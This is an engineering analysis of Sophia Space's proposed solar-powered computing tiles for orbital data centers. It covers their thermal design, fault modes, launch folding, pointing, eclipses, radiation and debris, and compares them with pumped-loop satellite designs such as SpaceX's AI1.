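The table shows the same model's results for the largest Jetson Orin that Sophia Space plans to use, a 60 W module measuring 100 by 87 millimeters. The module is allotted a quarter of the tile. The solid graphite is made by Boyd, a cooling-parts company, and the thick flexible sheet comes from MHW's *GTS Graphite Sheet*.

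| Spreader, 1 mm thick | Conductivity along the layer (W/m·K) | Drop for a 25 W card | Drop for a 60 W Orin | Mass per square meter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Solid annealed graphite | 1,700 | 3 °C | 9 °C | 2.3 kg |
| Stack of thin pyrolytic sheets | 1,500 | 4 °C | 11 °C | 1.9 kg |
| One thick flexible graphite sheet | 300–400 | 14–18 °C | 40–53 °C | 1.0–1.2 kg |
| Aluminum | 210 | 26 °C | 76 °C | 2.7 kg |

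An aluminum spreader would be adequate for the application's example, but not for the Orins at full power. To match the graphite, it would have to be 7 mm thick and weigh 19 kilograms per square meter. The spreaders alone would then weigh about 68 metric tons for a full module of roughly 3,500 tiles, compared with 7 for graphite. The inventors assume a rocket that lifts about 100 tons, so graphite is nearly essential for the large satellite.

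The two middle rows show that the highest conductivities on graphite data sheets apply only to thin sheets. MHW offers graphite with a conductivity of 1,000 or more only in sheets up to 0.125 mm thick, and its 1 mm sheet reaches 300 to 400. Boyd's thin pyrolytic sheets likewise conduct better than its thicker natural graphite. A flexible spreader that is both 1 mm thick and highly conductive would therefore be a stack of at least eight thin sheets, and heat would have to pass through the material bonding them.

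A 250 W chip is much harder to cool. It needs ten times the solar cell area, about four fifths of the tile, so the heat also has to travel farther. With the same 51 square centimeter footprint, the temperature drop through 1 mm of graphite rises from 4 °C to about 67 °C. The graphite under the chip would be at around 80 °C, which leaves almost no margin for the further drops across the joint and the chip's own package. Tripling the thickness would cut the drop through the graphite to about 22 °C, but the graphite would weigh nearly 6 kilograms per tile. The actual drops would be slightly smaller because the hot middle of the tile radiates more heat per unit area than the cooler edges.

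The one-square-meter tile therefore suits several low-power chips far better than one powerful chip. Four 60 W modules produce almost as much heat as the 250 W chip, but with them the temperature drop across the spreader is only 11 °C.

### Graphite, heat pipes or channels

Graphite carries heat passively, by conduction. Heat pipes are also passive. Liquid inside them evaporates at the hot end, the vapor condenses at the cold end, and a porous wick draws the liquid back. Vapor chambers work the same way.

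Microfluidic channels are tiny passages that carry liquid past the chips. The application doesn't specify what would move that liquid. Boiling or a wick would keep the tile passive, but a pump would make it active and remove the advantage that the company advertises. *Tether-Based Architecture for Solar-Powered Orbital AI Data Centers* (2025) describes a design that combines methods, with small pumps circulating water from the processors to the radiators and graphite sheets spreading the heat across the panels. Each computing node sheds about 2 kW this way with its electronics at about 80 °C.

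A vapor chamber can carry much more heat than graphite of the same thickness. The 2 mm chamber in *Reduced-Mass Orbital AI Inference via Integrated Solar, Compute, and Radiator Panels* takes 1 kW from a 140-square-centimeter module and spreads it over a panel 1.7 meters on a side, with an estimated temperature drop of about 5 °C. The chamber, radiator skin and supporting structure together weigh 2.4 kilograms per square meter. The temperature estimate comes from a rough analysis of parts that nobody has built yet.

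The chamber also has problems that a sheet of graphite doesn't. The water inside operates at about 0.04 bar, so on the launch pad the outside air would exert a net pressure of nearly 1 bar on the chamber. The paper proposes filling the chamber with helium for launch, venting the gas through a small valve on the way up, and then letting in water from a reservoir. Every panel would need that valve, and one small hole from debris could permanently empty the chamber.

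Freezing is a greater concern for Sophia Space. The example tile's radiator falls below 0 °C whenever its electronics draw less than about 220 W, so water in its heat pipes would freeze each time the workload dropped noticeably. Ammonia, the usual fluid in spacecraft heat pipes, stays liquid down to -78 °C, but an idle tile can get about that cold. Graphite works at all these temperatures, and Ralphs and colleagues report that its conductivity rises as it cools, peaking at about -113 °C.

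Graphite is the better choice for chips of 25 to 60 W. Heat pipes or vapor chambers become worthwhile if the company moves to larger tiles or much more powerful processors.

The application calls for a spreader and radiator that are either flexible or segmented, so that the tile can fold for launch. Solid annealed graphite is stiff and needs a protective shell, so it suits segments, while thin graphite sheets can bend. The Space Dynamics Laboratory in Utah builds flexible graphite straps for spacecraft. Ralphs and colleagues there cite a manufacturer's figure of more than 20,000 bending cycles for the sheet, and they flexed one of their own straps almost 300,000 times. The straps are a mature product, but the laboratory rated its radiators with embedded graphite bars at level 6 on NASA's nine-level readiness scale, which means a prototype had passed tests in realistic conditions but hadn't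 flown.

### Radiator skin

The outermost layer can be a separate aluminum skin or the back of the spreader. Leaving out the skin saves about 0.7 kilograms per square meter, for aluminum a quarter of a millimeter thick, and removes one joint from the heat's path. But the skin protects the soft graphite and gives paint a firm surface. Sophia Space has evidently chosen the skin, since DeMillo described the design to Payload as a heat spreader "pushed up against an aluminum alloy radiator".

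Henninger lists an emissivity of 0.03 for buffed aluminum, 0.76 to 0.84 for clear anodized samples and about 0.9 for many black and white paints. Buffed aluminum's low emissivity makes it a good material for the thermal break but poorly suited to the radiator's surface.

Sunlight darkens the paint on ordinary radiators. After about 1,000 hours of ultraviolet exposure, one white paint in Henninger's tables absorbed 44% of sunlight instead of 26%, but its emissivity was still 0.88. A tile's solar cells shade its radiator, so this darkening would barely affect it, and the company could even use black paint.

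### Joints

Two solid surfaces that look flat touch only at scattered high points. In air, the gas in the gaps between those points carries some heat across, but in a vacuum the gaps insulate. Liles and Amundsen give a range of 10 to 5,000 watts per square meter per degree for such contacts, with 250 as a typical value for bare metal on metal.

The joint between the chip and the spreader matters most because all the heat passes through a small area there. At the typical value, the temperature would drop 20 °C across the Qualcomm card's joint, five times the drop in the graphite. If the heat came out through a package of 10 square centimeters instead of the whole card, the drop would be 100 °C. The pads, greases and foils in NASA's list of interface materials reduce the 20 °C drop to between 1 and 4 °C. Chips, memory and converters also differ in height, so a flat spreader can't press directly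 on all of them, and some need a thicker pad to fill the gap.

Good contact matters much less at the second joint, between the spreader and the radiator skin, because the heat has by then spread over the whole square meter. Even with bare metal contact, the temperature drop across the joint is only about 1 °C. At the bottom of the range, where the surfaces barely touch, it would be about 28 °C.

With good joints, a 25 W processor's outer case would be only about 6 °C warmer than the coolest part of the radiator around it. The temperature drop inside the package adds to this difference and depends on the chip.

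The vapor chamber's low figure is also doubtful because of the joints. *Reduced-Mass Orbital AI Inference via Integrated Solar, Compute, and Radiator Panels* estimates a temperature drop of 5 to 7 °C along the whole path from the chips to the radiator. With the best material in NASA's list, a 140-square-centimeter joint carrying 1 kW would alone have a drop of about 13 °C. The design therefore needs a soldered joint or one that conducts heat about as well.

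### How a broken heat path would show

A poor thermal contact heats one processor while its neighbors and the radiator stay at their normal temperatures. The temperature difference grows in proportion to the power the chip draws, so an operator can confirm the fault by varying the chip's workload. Launch vibration could loosen a pad that passed every ground test.

A damaged film warms everything in the tile at once except the solar cells, even though the processors draw no more power. The solar cells get cooler and generate slightly more electricity. If a support broke and the hot film sagged onto the circuit board, the warming would start in one spot. In the worst case, with no insulation left, the temperature would reach 64 °C, the same as in a panel without a thermal break, and the electronics could survive that.

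When folding cracks the spreader, the processor next to the crack gets hotter and the radiator beyond it gets colder. If a crack blocked all heat from reaching half of a 25 W card's 817 square centimeters of radiator, the other half would have to radiate at about 66 °C instead of 19 °C. A punctured heat pipe would cause similar temperature changes.

Cold can cause faults when the tile is idle, because its back can be colder than -70 °C. For comparison, Astrobotic (2023), a company that builds lunar landers, rates one of its space computers with DDR4 memory for operation from 0 to 85 °C and storage at -40 °C or above. In an idle tile, memory could produce errors or fail to start, and a typical lithium battery can't safely charge below freezing. These faults would appear after a quiet period or a shutdown and might disappear once the tile warmed up.

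Warming the entire tile to 0 °C would take about 220 W, most of the power it generates, so the "modest heating" in Aerospace America's report can only mean small heaters on parts that have little contact with the spreader. The application allows this because it requires contact with the spreader only for components that give off a lot of heat. Electric heaters are technically active devices, but NASA notes that engineers often count them as passive because nearly every spacecraft has them.

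To tell these faults apart, the company needs several temperature readings per tile. Liles and Amundsen advise thermal engineers to put sensors on as many important components as possible early in the design, even if some are used only in ground tests. Sophia Space's operating system monitors each tile's temperature and workload and can shift computing elsewhere. Shifting work away helps cool a hot chip, but it would make a cold tile colder. Since tiles share no heat, a neighbor can't warm the cold tile, so the software would have to send it more work or switch on its heaters.

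## Joining tiles into a satellite and keeping it running

Sophia Space plans to sell tiles in small numbers before building large satellites from them. Aerospace America lists three products: a single tile or small rack on a customer's spacecraft, an array of about 40 tiles that flies on its own, and an orbital data center of about 2,500 tiles. The patent application, *Space-Based Data Centers*, deals mostly with an even larger module, 60 meters on a side. Many of the problems of launching and steering a sheet that size barely exist at 40 tiles.

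### Four quads in one tile

In the patent's example, each quad, a quarter of the tile, has 51 W available after conversion losses. In each of the three compute quads, two 25 W processor cards use nearly all of that, leaving almost none for memory or storage beyond what the cards carry. The support quad uses its power to charge the battery and run the switch that connects the tile to the network.

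The application calls for 100 watt-hours of storage, apparently per tile, which would run the six processors for about half an hour.

The application's claims describe the three-to-one split differently, as three whole compute tiles grouped with one support tile. In that version, the support tile's battery could power neighboring tiles only through copper wires. The design Alkalai described to GeekWire has no such wires, so the company evidently chose to put a battery and a switch in every tile.

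Its current tile also has four processors instead of the example's six. In an interview with the consulting firm KPMG (2025), DeMillo put the tile's capacity at "the equivalent of four enterprise-class servers", which the company calls blades. That estimate is generous, since a data center server usually draws several hundred watts and a blade has about 60. If each quad now holds a blade, the battery and switch have to share space with the blades.

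When a converter fails, one quad stops responding and the others keep working. A failed switch is worse because it leaves three healthy quads unable to send out their results. A dead battery causes no symptoms in sunlight, but the tile goes offline at the next eclipse and comes back as soon as sunlight returns.

### What tiles share and what they don't

Keeping the power local saves wiring. Collecting the output of 3,500 tiles at the center of the module, at 100 volts and with a 2% loss, would take about 1.5 tons of copper. Local power also keeps faults from spreading, because a short circuit in one tile can't pull down the voltage in the next. *Operations, Maintenance, and Industrial Scaling of MW-Class Orbital Data Centers* lists common power buses and shared cooling lines among the things that can disable many computers at once, and an array of tiles has neither.

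The drawback is that idle tiles can't share their power or radiators with busy ones. If half the tiles have no work, their sunlight just warms their solar cells, while each busy tile is still limited to 259 W. If wires let a busy tile borrow its neighbor's output, it could draw about 500 W, and its own radiator would warm only to about 51 °C. So being unable to share radiators matters little compared with being unable to share power. How much the power limit matters depends on the work. Thousands of separate image-analysis jobs can be spread evenly over the tiles, but a burst of requests for data that only a few tiles hold can't.

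Failures also reduce computing more when tiles don't share power. If 5% of the tiles lose their solar cells and a different 5% lose their processors, the module loses about 10% of its computing. With shared power it would lose 5%, because the tiles with dead processors could power the ones with dead cells.

The application proposes the same tree-shaped data network that ordinary data centers use. Each tile has a top-of-rack switch, which in a data center on the ground sits above a cabinet of servers. Fibers connect these switches to aggregation switches near the middle of the module, and core routers connect the aggregation switches to the outside. Light crosses 60 meters of fiber in about 0.3 microseconds, so distance isn't a problem, but power may limit the links. The aggregation switches occupy a ring of 36 square meters, which would supply about 9 kW if covered with solar cells, or 2.7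 W for each of 3,500 links. An optical transceiver that handles 800 gigabits per second needs around 15 W, so these links would have to be far slower.

That works for many small jobs, but it poorly suits a large language model spread over hundreds of tiles, whose processors have to exchange results constantly. *Reduced-Mass Orbital AI Inference via Integrated Solar, Compute, and Radiator Panels* divides one such model among 512 panels and connects neighboring panels directly with half-meter copper links that carry 800 gigabits per second. Alkalai's tiles could also have direct fiber links to their neighbors, but the application doesn't describe any.

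Failures are harder to diagnose because each tile's only connection is fiber. From the central switches, a tile with a cut fiber looks the same as a dead one. A second fiber to a neighboring tile would show whether the tile still works and, if it does, keep it in use. A failed aggregation switch is easier to recognize because a whole block of tiles loses contact at once.

### The module and the string

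A satellite bus 2.5 meters square sits at the center of the module and handles propulsion, pointing and communications. Its solar array surrounds it, filling the rest of an 8-meter square. If the array generated as much power per square meter as the tiles, it would produce about 15 kW. The aggregation switches surround the array, and the tiles fill the rest of the module.

The inventors' full data center is a "string of pearls" of 100 such modules, following one another around the same orbit about 1 kilometer apart. Together they would store 100 petabytes. The modules would send their data to relay satellites at about 500 kilometers, which would send it to the ground. Each module lies roughly in the plane of the orbit, so neighbors are edge-on to each other and don't shade or warm one another.

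Light takes about a third of a millisecond to travel the length of the string, a thousand times longer than it takes to cross a module, so work that requires constant data exchange has to stay inside one module. The string is better for independent jobs or for keeping copies of data in many places. The application lists data survivability as one of three uses, along with computing that needs quick answers and computing that can wait.

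To grow from 100 to 150 MW, the operator adds 50 modules and the existing ones adjust. Each module has a command system that must handle the changing number of modules. The modules also have to control their spacing precisely. A module that orbits just one meter lower than its neighbor gains about 135 meters on it per day and would close the gap in about a week. The first sign of a leaking thruster or a faulty position sensor would be a slowly shrinking gap.

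### Folding the sheet for launch

A 60-meter square has to fit into a rocket a few meters wide, so the application puts the electronics on flexible circuit boards that roll up in one direction and bend in the other. It also cites two designs for very large solar arrays: MegaFlex, which opens like a fan, and MegaROSA, which unrolls.

DeMillo told Payload that a folded array of about 2,500 tiles should fit inside the nose of a Falcon 9. This is plausible by volume, since the tiles add up to 25 cubic meters and the nose has room for well over 100. Weight is a tighter limit. A Falcon 9 lifts at most 22.8 tons to low orbit, and less to a sun-synchronous one, so each tile would have to weigh under 9 kilograms, including its share of the frame and the bus.

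Rolling a tile one centimeter thick to a radius of 2.5 meters would stretch its outer face by 0.2% if its layers are firmly bonded, which is close to what brittle solar cells can take. *Reduced-Mass Orbital AI Inference via Integrated Solar, Compute, and Radiator Panels* proposes a roll with that radius for an array 20 meters wide and 2,200 meters long, but the panels are thinner and the array would launch on a Starship, which has a much wider hold than a Falcon 9. On the smaller rocket, it seems more practical to keep the tiles flat and fold the array along the joints between them, though the optical fibers would then have to withstand a sharp bend at every fold.

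In 2023 Caltech's DOLCE experiment, part of its space solar project, unfolded one structure of this family in orbit, a frame of thin composite strips about 1.8 meters on a side. During deployment, a wire snagged and damaged the connection between a boom and the frame. Later, part of the frame jammed under the deployment mechanism, which had never happened in the laboratory. Pellegrino's team got it open by letting sunlight warm the structure and using its motors to shake it loose. The frame carried no solar cells, processors or radiators.

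The application's module has about 1,100 times the area of that frame. Larger arrays have unrolled successfully, including the International Space Station's, which produce about 28 kW each, but they hold only solar cells and their wiring. Folding therefore works in principle, but nobody has yet tried it with a sheet full of computers close to this size.

A larger sheet is also floppier. *Operations, Maintenance, and Industrial Scaling of MW-Class Orbital Data Centers* gives the standard rule that a beam's lowest vibration frequency falls with the square of its length. If DOLCE's frame grew to 60 meters with the same stiffness and weight per meter, it would vibrate about 1,100 times more slowly, so a vibration that took one second would take about 18 minutes. Every thruster firing would set off slow waves that the steering system would have to avoid amplifying.

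If one fold stays shut, the tiles inside it get no sunlight and can't radiate heat, so the module loses a straight row or a corner of tiles. The other tiles can still start working because they have their own power. But the module will be lopsided, so sunlight and gravity will twist it.

### Facing the Sun

In a dawn-dusk orbit, the angle between the Sun's direction and the perpendicular to the orbital plane changes through the year because the Earth's axis is tilted. At 800 kilometers, it reaches about 32° near one solstice. The module can tilt to follow the Sun or lie flat in the orbital plane and receive weaker light.

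The application describes four swiveling thrusters around the bus that steer the satellite and change its orbit. One example is the Halo 12, which expels electrically charged gas and pushes with 0.10 newtons. Mounted 1 meter from the center of gravity, one Halo 12 produces a torque, or twist, of 0.10 newton-meters, 80 times what the inventors say the module needs. They conclude that it would need to fire for only about 110 hours a year, or 18 minutes a day.

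That estimate is reasonable for sunlight pressure. Sunlight pushes on the whole sheet with about 0.016 newtons, and it would produce the inventors' torque if the push were centered 8 centimeters away from the center of gravity. The estimate leaves out gravity, or assumes that the module never tilts. Once the sheet leans out of the orbital plane, the Earth pulls slightly harder on its lower parts than on its upper ones and twists it back. Averaged over an orbit, the torque on a square sheet is

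torque = ¾ × n² × (M × L² ÷ 12) × sin(2δ)

n is the rate at which the module circles the Earth, 0.00104 radians per second at 800 kilometers. M is the mass, L is the length of a side and δ is the tilt. The inventors give no mass for the module. Its graphite spreaders and aluminum skins alone would weigh more than 9 tons, and with batteries, solar cells and electronics, 15 tons is a fair guess. At a tilt of 32°, the torque is then about 3 newton-meters, more than 30 times what the thruster can counter. Even firing nonstop, the thruster could hold a tilt of no more than about 0.8°.

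The easiest solution is to leave the module flat in the orbital plane, where this torque vanishes. The module would then lose at most 15% of its sunlight, near the solstice. Thrusters at the edges of the sheet would have 30 times the leverage, but they would have to fire almost constantly at that time of year. The early products largely avoid the problem because they are smaller. If the weight per square meter stays the same, the torque grows with the square of the area, so it would be about 8,000 times smaller on a 40-tile array.

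Engineers at the University of Pennsylvania want to use such forces rather than counteract them. Penn Engineering's *Powering AI From Space, at Scale* (2026) describes a tether up to tens of kilometers long that carries computers and solar panels. Gravity and the tether's orbital motion pull it straight, and sunlight pressure on slightly angled panels keeps them facing the Sun without thrusters. So far the design exists only in simulation.

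Lying flat in the plane also reduces drag, because the module moves edge-on through the thin atmosphere. At 800 kilometers, drag is tiny even broadside. But the application also allows a rocket to release the module at 500 kilometers, where it would unfold before climbing. If it turned broadside there, drag would reach about 0.12 newtons in average solar conditions, more than one thruster can produce. The climb would take about nine months with one thruster, or about ten weeks with all four. It would be better to climb first and unfold later.

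Unlike a fault in one tile, a pointing fault affects every tile at once. Each tile's power falls by the same percentage, and if the module keeps turning, the solar cells go dark and sunlight begins to fall on the radiators.

### Eclipses

The same 32° angle that complicates steering also takes the module into the Earth's shadow. At 800 kilometers, eclipses of up to 17 minutes occur on every orbit for about ten weeks a year. *Tether-Based Architecture for Solar-Powered Orbital AI Data Centers* puts the lowest orbit without eclipses at about 1,600 kilometers. Eclipses still last up to 13 minutes in a dawn-dusk orbit at 1,000 kilometers, which *Reduced-Mass Orbital AI Inference via Integrated Solar, Compute, and Radiator Panels* wrongly treats as free of them.

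Running a tile at its full 259 W through a 17-minute eclipse takes 73 watt-hours, so a new 100 watt-hour battery would be enough. But the satellite would go through around a thousand eclipses a year, and draining a battery that deeply each time wears it out. An operator would probably shut down some of the processors during eclipses, which is simple if the work can wait a quarter of an hour.

A module's batteries would store 350 kilowatt-hours in total. At the 75 to 150 usable watt-hours per kilogram that *Operations, Maintenance, and Industrial Scaling of MW-Class Orbital Data Centers* assumes, they would weigh 2.3 to 4.7 tons. For an ordinary low orbit with 35 minutes of darkness, the paper estimates 4.9 to 9.7 tons of batteries per megawatt of computing. Raising the orbit to 1,600 kilometers would eliminate the eclipses but expose the chips to more radiation.

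Eclipses also strain the structure. The solar cells are so thin that they would cool from about 100 °C to below freezing within a couple of minutes and heat up again just as quickly. Such cycles fatigue solder joints and cell connections. The first sign of cracks would be small power losses that come and go with temperature, often right after the module leaves the shadow.

### Radiation

A single fast particle can flip a bit in memory, crash a processor or cause a latchup, which is an internal short circuit that can burn out the chip unless something cuts the power quickly. Over years, the accumulated radiation dose also degrades transistors and solar cells.

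A thin tile gives its chips little protection from radiation. A quarter millimeter of aluminum and a millimeter of graphite stop about as much radiation as one millimeter of aluminum, and the sunlit side has even less shielding. Electronics boxes on satellites commonly have aluminum walls two or three millimeters thick. Adding 2 mm of aluminum to each face of every processor card would add only about a third of a kilogram per tile, but it would take up nearly all of the 4.5 mm left for electronics. A thin sheet of a denser metal such as tantalum would be more practical. The application mentions no shielding and relies on a low-radiation orbit.

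*Operations, Maintenance, and Industrial Scaling of MW-Class Orbital Data Centers* reports that commercial computing modules have shown useful tolerance in radiation tests. It still recommends testing every type of device and adding current limits, memory protection and watchdogs, which are timers that restart a frozen processor. Operators can often recognize radiation errors because they cluster over the poles and the South Atlantic, where more particles reach low orbits, whereas errors from heat vary with the workload.

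Atomic oxygen, which consists of single oxygen atoms in the upper atmosphere, erodes plastics. At the altitude of the International Space Station, it could erode through an exposed 7-micron Kapton film within about two months. In a tile, the solar cells cover the film, and there is much less atomic oxygen at 800 kilometers. Only the edges and the gaps between cells would need a protective coating, unless the module first spent months at a lower altitude.

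### Debris

The application gives 800 kilometers as the preferred altitude, partly because the orbit has "low congestion". That is true of working satellites but not of debris. China destroyed a satellite at about 865 kilometers in a 2007 weapons test, and two satellites collided at about 790 kilometers in 2009. Many of the fragments are still there because the air is too thin to bring them down quickly, and they have made this one of the most littered regions of low orbit.

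The expected number of debris hits is the rate per square meter times the area times the years in orbit. A module has an area of 3,600 square meters, so it will certainly be hit, and its losses depend on how much each hit destroys. The application doesn't discuss debris. DeMillo told KPMG that debris may destroy a single tile or blade while the rest of the system keeps working. This is credible for small particles, because a tile has no coolant to lose and heat can still flow around a hole in graphite or aluminum, though by a longer path. If each tile had a 1% chance per year of a disabling hit, a figure chosen only for illustration, the module would lose about 6% of its tiles in six years.

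Small hits would not upset the module's pointing either. If a one-millimeter aluminum grain struck the sheet's edge at 10 kilometers per second, the thruster could cancel the resulting motion in about four seconds. In the Pennsylvania engineers' simulations, repeated micrometeoroid strikes turned their tethered system by only a few degrees before the motion died down.

Larger fragments are more dangerous. A ten-centimeter fragment could tear through the frame or hit the bus, and without the bus, 3,500 working tiles would have no router, thrusters or link to the ground. Radars track most objects of that size, so the module can usually avoid them. One thruster could raise its orbit by 60 meters in about 80 minutes. Most tracking misses fragments of around a centimeter, which can still damage a thin sheet.

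When something strikes a tile, the tile would lose some or all of its power just as the pointing system registered a small jolt. The jolt would distinguish a strike from failures caused by radiation or worn-out parts, which don't produce one.

### Software in place of a repair crew

Sophia Space has added the Sophia Orbital Operating System (SOOS) to the application's design for handling failures. DeMillo described it to GeekWire as an autonomous system that "takes the place of an IT person". It shifts work away from hot or failed tiles and installs updates and security patches.

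DeMillo's claim that SOOS will "route around dead tiles" doesn't quite match the network described in the patent application. That network is a tree, so no tile relays another tile's data, and a dead tile doesn't block the others. The weak points are the aggregation switches and core routers, which software can bypass only if there are spares with their own fibers. Either the company has since added direct links between tiles, or DeMillo meant only that SOOS stops sending work to dead tiles.

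Moving a job also requires a surviving copy of its data. The patent application's 100 petabytes of storage, spread over 350,000 tiles, come to about 286 gigabytes per tile. If every tile's data is also copied to another tile, only half of that capacity is usable. Without copies, the operator has to send lost data up again or restart the job.

The riskiest fault may be in SOOS itself, because separate power supplies don't help if every tile installs the same faulty update. *Operations, Maintenance, and Industrial Scaling of MW-Class Orbital Data Centers* recommends updating a small group of tiles first and keeping a protected older version that ground operators can always restore. Operators could recognize a bad update because healthy tiles would fail in the order in which they installed it.

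### Replacing what wears out

The application gives no procedure for replacing a single tile in orbit. Broken tiles stay in place, and the module slows down until the operator replaces the whole module. DeMillo told KPMG that people could swap tiles attached to a space station.

According to Aerospace America, the data center as a whole could last 30 years, with the company replacing hardware roughly every six years to make up for radiation and debris damage. No tile would therefore have to last the full 30 years. DeMillo told KPMG that there would be five to six replacement launches over that period. A strict six-year cycle needs only four, so the company seems to be allowing for one or two unplanned launches.

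Replacing entire satellites usually requires launching more mass than repairing them. *Operations, Maintenance, and Industrial Scaling of MW-Class Orbital Data Centers* considers 100 kW satellites of 5 tons each. Replacing them whole every four years would mean launching 12.5 tons per year for each megawatt of computing, ten times as much as replacing only the computer cartridges. In the paper's normal case, complete upkeep with robots takes about 6.6 tons per megawatt per year. A 15-ton module of tiles that delivers 525 kW to its processors and is replaced whole every six years would take about 5 tons. If the tiles turn out that light, Sophia Space can do without repair robots and still launch no more mass than a competitor that uses them.

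Getting new chips would still be slower. According to the same paper, operators will replace processors every three to five years, well before they fail, because better ones come out. A Sophia Space customer would have to wait for the next module, or the company would have to discard working solar cells and radiators.

To retire a module, the operator cuts power to parts of it, has it signal to the others that it is leaving, and removes its addresses from the network. The module then leaves the formation under its own thrust. Either a replacement unfolds, flies to the empty place and joins the network, or the remaining modules close the gap. DeMillo says old tiles burn up when they re-enter the atmosphere.

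All of this requires modules that still respond to commands. If one failed and began to tumble, it would experience more drag than its neighbors, sink, and pull ahead. With gaps of only 1 kilometer, it could reach the next module within a few days, having sunk by less than its own height. The neighbor would have to move, and perhaps others farther along the string would too. Unless another spacecraft retrieved it, the failed module would probably stay in orbit for a decade or more.

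## Choosing between tiles and separate radiators

Sophia Space's tile sheds each chip's heat through the panel behind it. Most companies planning orbital data centers use a more traditional layout, in which the processors are packed into one box and a pumped liquid carries their heat to radiator panels separate from the solar array. According to *Reduced-Mass Orbital AI Inference via Integrated Solar, Compute, and Radiator Panels*, designers usually run such a radiator hot so that it can be small and light.

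For the same power, both layouts need about the same area of solar cells. They differ in how hot the electronics run, what can leak or wear out, and which chips they can carry.

### How a pumped loop works

In a pumped loop, liquid flows through cold plates, which are metal blocks with narrow channels pressed against the chips. The liquid warms up, travels through pipes to the radiator, cools there and returns to the pump. The required flow is

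flow = P ÷ (c × ΔT)

P is the heat in watts, c is the heat that one kilogram of liquid absorbs per degree of warming, and ΔT is how much the liquid warms as it passes the chips. For water, c is about 4,190 joules, so carrying away 150 kW with a 10 °C rise takes 3.6 kilograms of water per second.

The pump's power is the pressure drop times the volume pumped per second, divided by the pump's efficiency. At a pressure drop of 2 bar and an efficiency of 50%, the pump would draw about 1.4 kW, or 1% of the heat it moves, far less than the satellite would lose in its power converters. Halving the water's temperature rise to 5 °C would keep the chips cooler, but it would double the flow and roughly quadruple the pressure drop in the same pipes, so the pump would draw about eight times as much power. Wider pipes would avoid this increase, but they weigh more and hold more liquid. Letting the liquid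 boil at the chips would reduce the flow needed, because evaporation absorbs a lot of heat, but boiling loops are harder to control.

The International Space Station uses separate radiators on a large scale. Water loops collect heat inside the cabin, where leaking ammonia would poison the crew, and pass it to ammonia loops outside. The system rejects roughly 70 kW across 422 square meters of radiator, according to Tom's Hardware's *Elon Musk's first-gen orbital data center craft*, which cites the research firm SemiAnalysis. That is only 166 W per square meter, because the ammonia has to leave the radiators at about 3 °C to cool the cabin, and a surface that cold emits little heat. Processors can run much hotter, so a data center's radiator can be far smaller for the same heat load.

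In 2010, an ammonia pump in one of the International Space Station's cooling loops failed, which shut down half of the station's external cooling. Astronauts needed three spacewalks to replace the pump. A satellite without a crew has to launch with its spare pumps already connected.

### What SpaceX, Nvidia, Google and Starcloud are building

SpaceX calls its planned constellation Starmind and the first satellite design AI1. SpaceX's *STARMIND* page lists a computing payload of 120 kW on average and 150 kW at peak, a wingspan of 70 meters and a height of 20 meters. The company says the satellite can take processors from any maker. The average is a little less than the power draw of one large AI rack on the ground, the Nvidia GB300, which Tom's Hardware puts at around 140 kW.

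According to Quartz (2026), the solar array produces 150 kW at 250 W per square meter, so its area is 600 square meters. At the average chip load, 30 kW remains for converters, pumps, lasers and other equipment. At peak load, the chips alone would use the array's entire output, so SpaceX presumably expects batteries to power the other equipment for short periods.

Notebookcheck's *SpaceX lists AI1 satellite cooling specs for Starmind data center in space* reports that AI1 has 110 square meters of liquid radiators, redundant pumped loops and shielding against small debris. The 110 square meters must be the area of the panels, with both faces emitting heat. If each face absorbs about 50 W per square meter of the Earth's infrared, the radiators then have to reach 73 °C to shed 150 kW. If the 110 square meters counted both faces together, they would have to reach about 135 °C, which is too hot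 for the chips.

With the radiator at 73 °C, only 12 °C remains before some processors' overheating protection starts at 85 °C. The temperature drops across the chips, cold plates and pipes must together fit within that margin, so AI1 probably can't run at peak power for long unless its chips tolerate unusually high temperatures. At 120 kW of heat, the radiator would settle at 56 °C, which leaves a margin of 29 °C.

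Elon Musk has dismissed doubts about the cooling by pointing to SpaceX's more than 10,000 Starlink satellites. They give the company relevant experience with radiators and mass production, but none of them cools a full rack of AI processors. The first AI1 prototypes are due to fly in early 2027.

On December 1, 2026, NVIDIA (2026) announced Kyber Galaxy, a computer for orbital data centers that it is designing with SpaceX. It holds 72 Rubin GPUs, the graphics processors that do most AI work, and 36 Vera CPUs. GeekRadar's *NVIDIA’s Kyber Galaxy fits 72 GPUs into a smaller box* (2026) describes 18 blades of processors and nine of switches, cooled by a liquid loop with radiators that unfold in orbit. NVIDIA is aiming for a launch in 2027 and a third of the mass and volume of the equivalent rack on Earth. Faisal's *Nvidia and SpaceX Will Put Vera Rubin AI Supercomputers in Orbit* (2026) puts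 the computer's weight at roughly half a metric ton. Neither that weight nor the planned reduction includes the solar array and radiators.

Nvidia gives a peak of 3.6 exaflops (3.6 billion billion operations per second) per satellite, in a 4-bit number format suited to running AI models. It hasn't given a figure for sustained performance, which would depend on how much heat the satellite can shed.

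Google launched a prototype for its Suncatcher project around October 1, 2026. The project would fly laser-linked satellites in close formation, carrying Google's own AI chips (TPUs). Starcloud's H100, already in orbit, draws at most 700 W. At the 633 W per square meter in Starcloud's white paper, a two-sided panel of about 1.1 square meters would cool it. Its flight is therefore better evidence for running one such chip in orbit than for cooling a rack of them there. Alkalai told GeekWire that neither Starmind nor Starcloud's planned constellation appears designed for passive cooling.

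### The same 150 kilowatts, built both ways

Suppose a satellite generates 150 kW and turns all of it into heat. Tiles that produce 259 W per square meter would need to cover 579 square meters. After the 20% conversion loss given in the patent application, 120 kW reaches the electronics, the same as AI1's average payload. The backs of the tiles serve as the radiator and settle at about 9 °C.

A separate radiator at 60 °C emits 629 W per square meter from each face, or 1,258 W from both. If nothing else warms it, it needs an area of 119 square meters. The Earth's infrared raises that to about 129 square meters, even with the panel edge-on to the planet. The panel also has to stay edge-on to the Sun. If it turned 10° away, fresh white paint on the sunlit face would absorb another 60 W per square meter, and the required area would rise to about 136 square meters. The tile avoids this problem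 because its solar cells shade the back.

The separate radiator is smaller than the sheet of tiles mostly because it is hotter and emits from both sides. To run as cool as the tiles, it would need an area of about 270 square meters. The small radiator doesn't make the whole satellite smaller, because the satellite also needs a solar array. AI1's array and radiators add up to 710 square meters. *Rings in the Sky* (2026), a study of how orbital data centers would affect astronomy, reports that SpaceX told US regulators to expect a total cross section of about 800 square meters per satellite. The tile layout saves perhaps a fifth of the area.

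| For 150 kW of electricity | Tiles | Central box with separate radiator |
|---|---|---|
| Solar array | 579 m² | 600 m² |
| Additional radiator panels | None | 110–130 m² |
| Radiator temperature | 9 °C | 60–73 °C |
| Mass of the parts that spread and radiate heat | 0.7–1.7 tons | About 0.6 tons, plus pumps and liquid |
| Copper to collect the power | None between tiles | About 55 kg |
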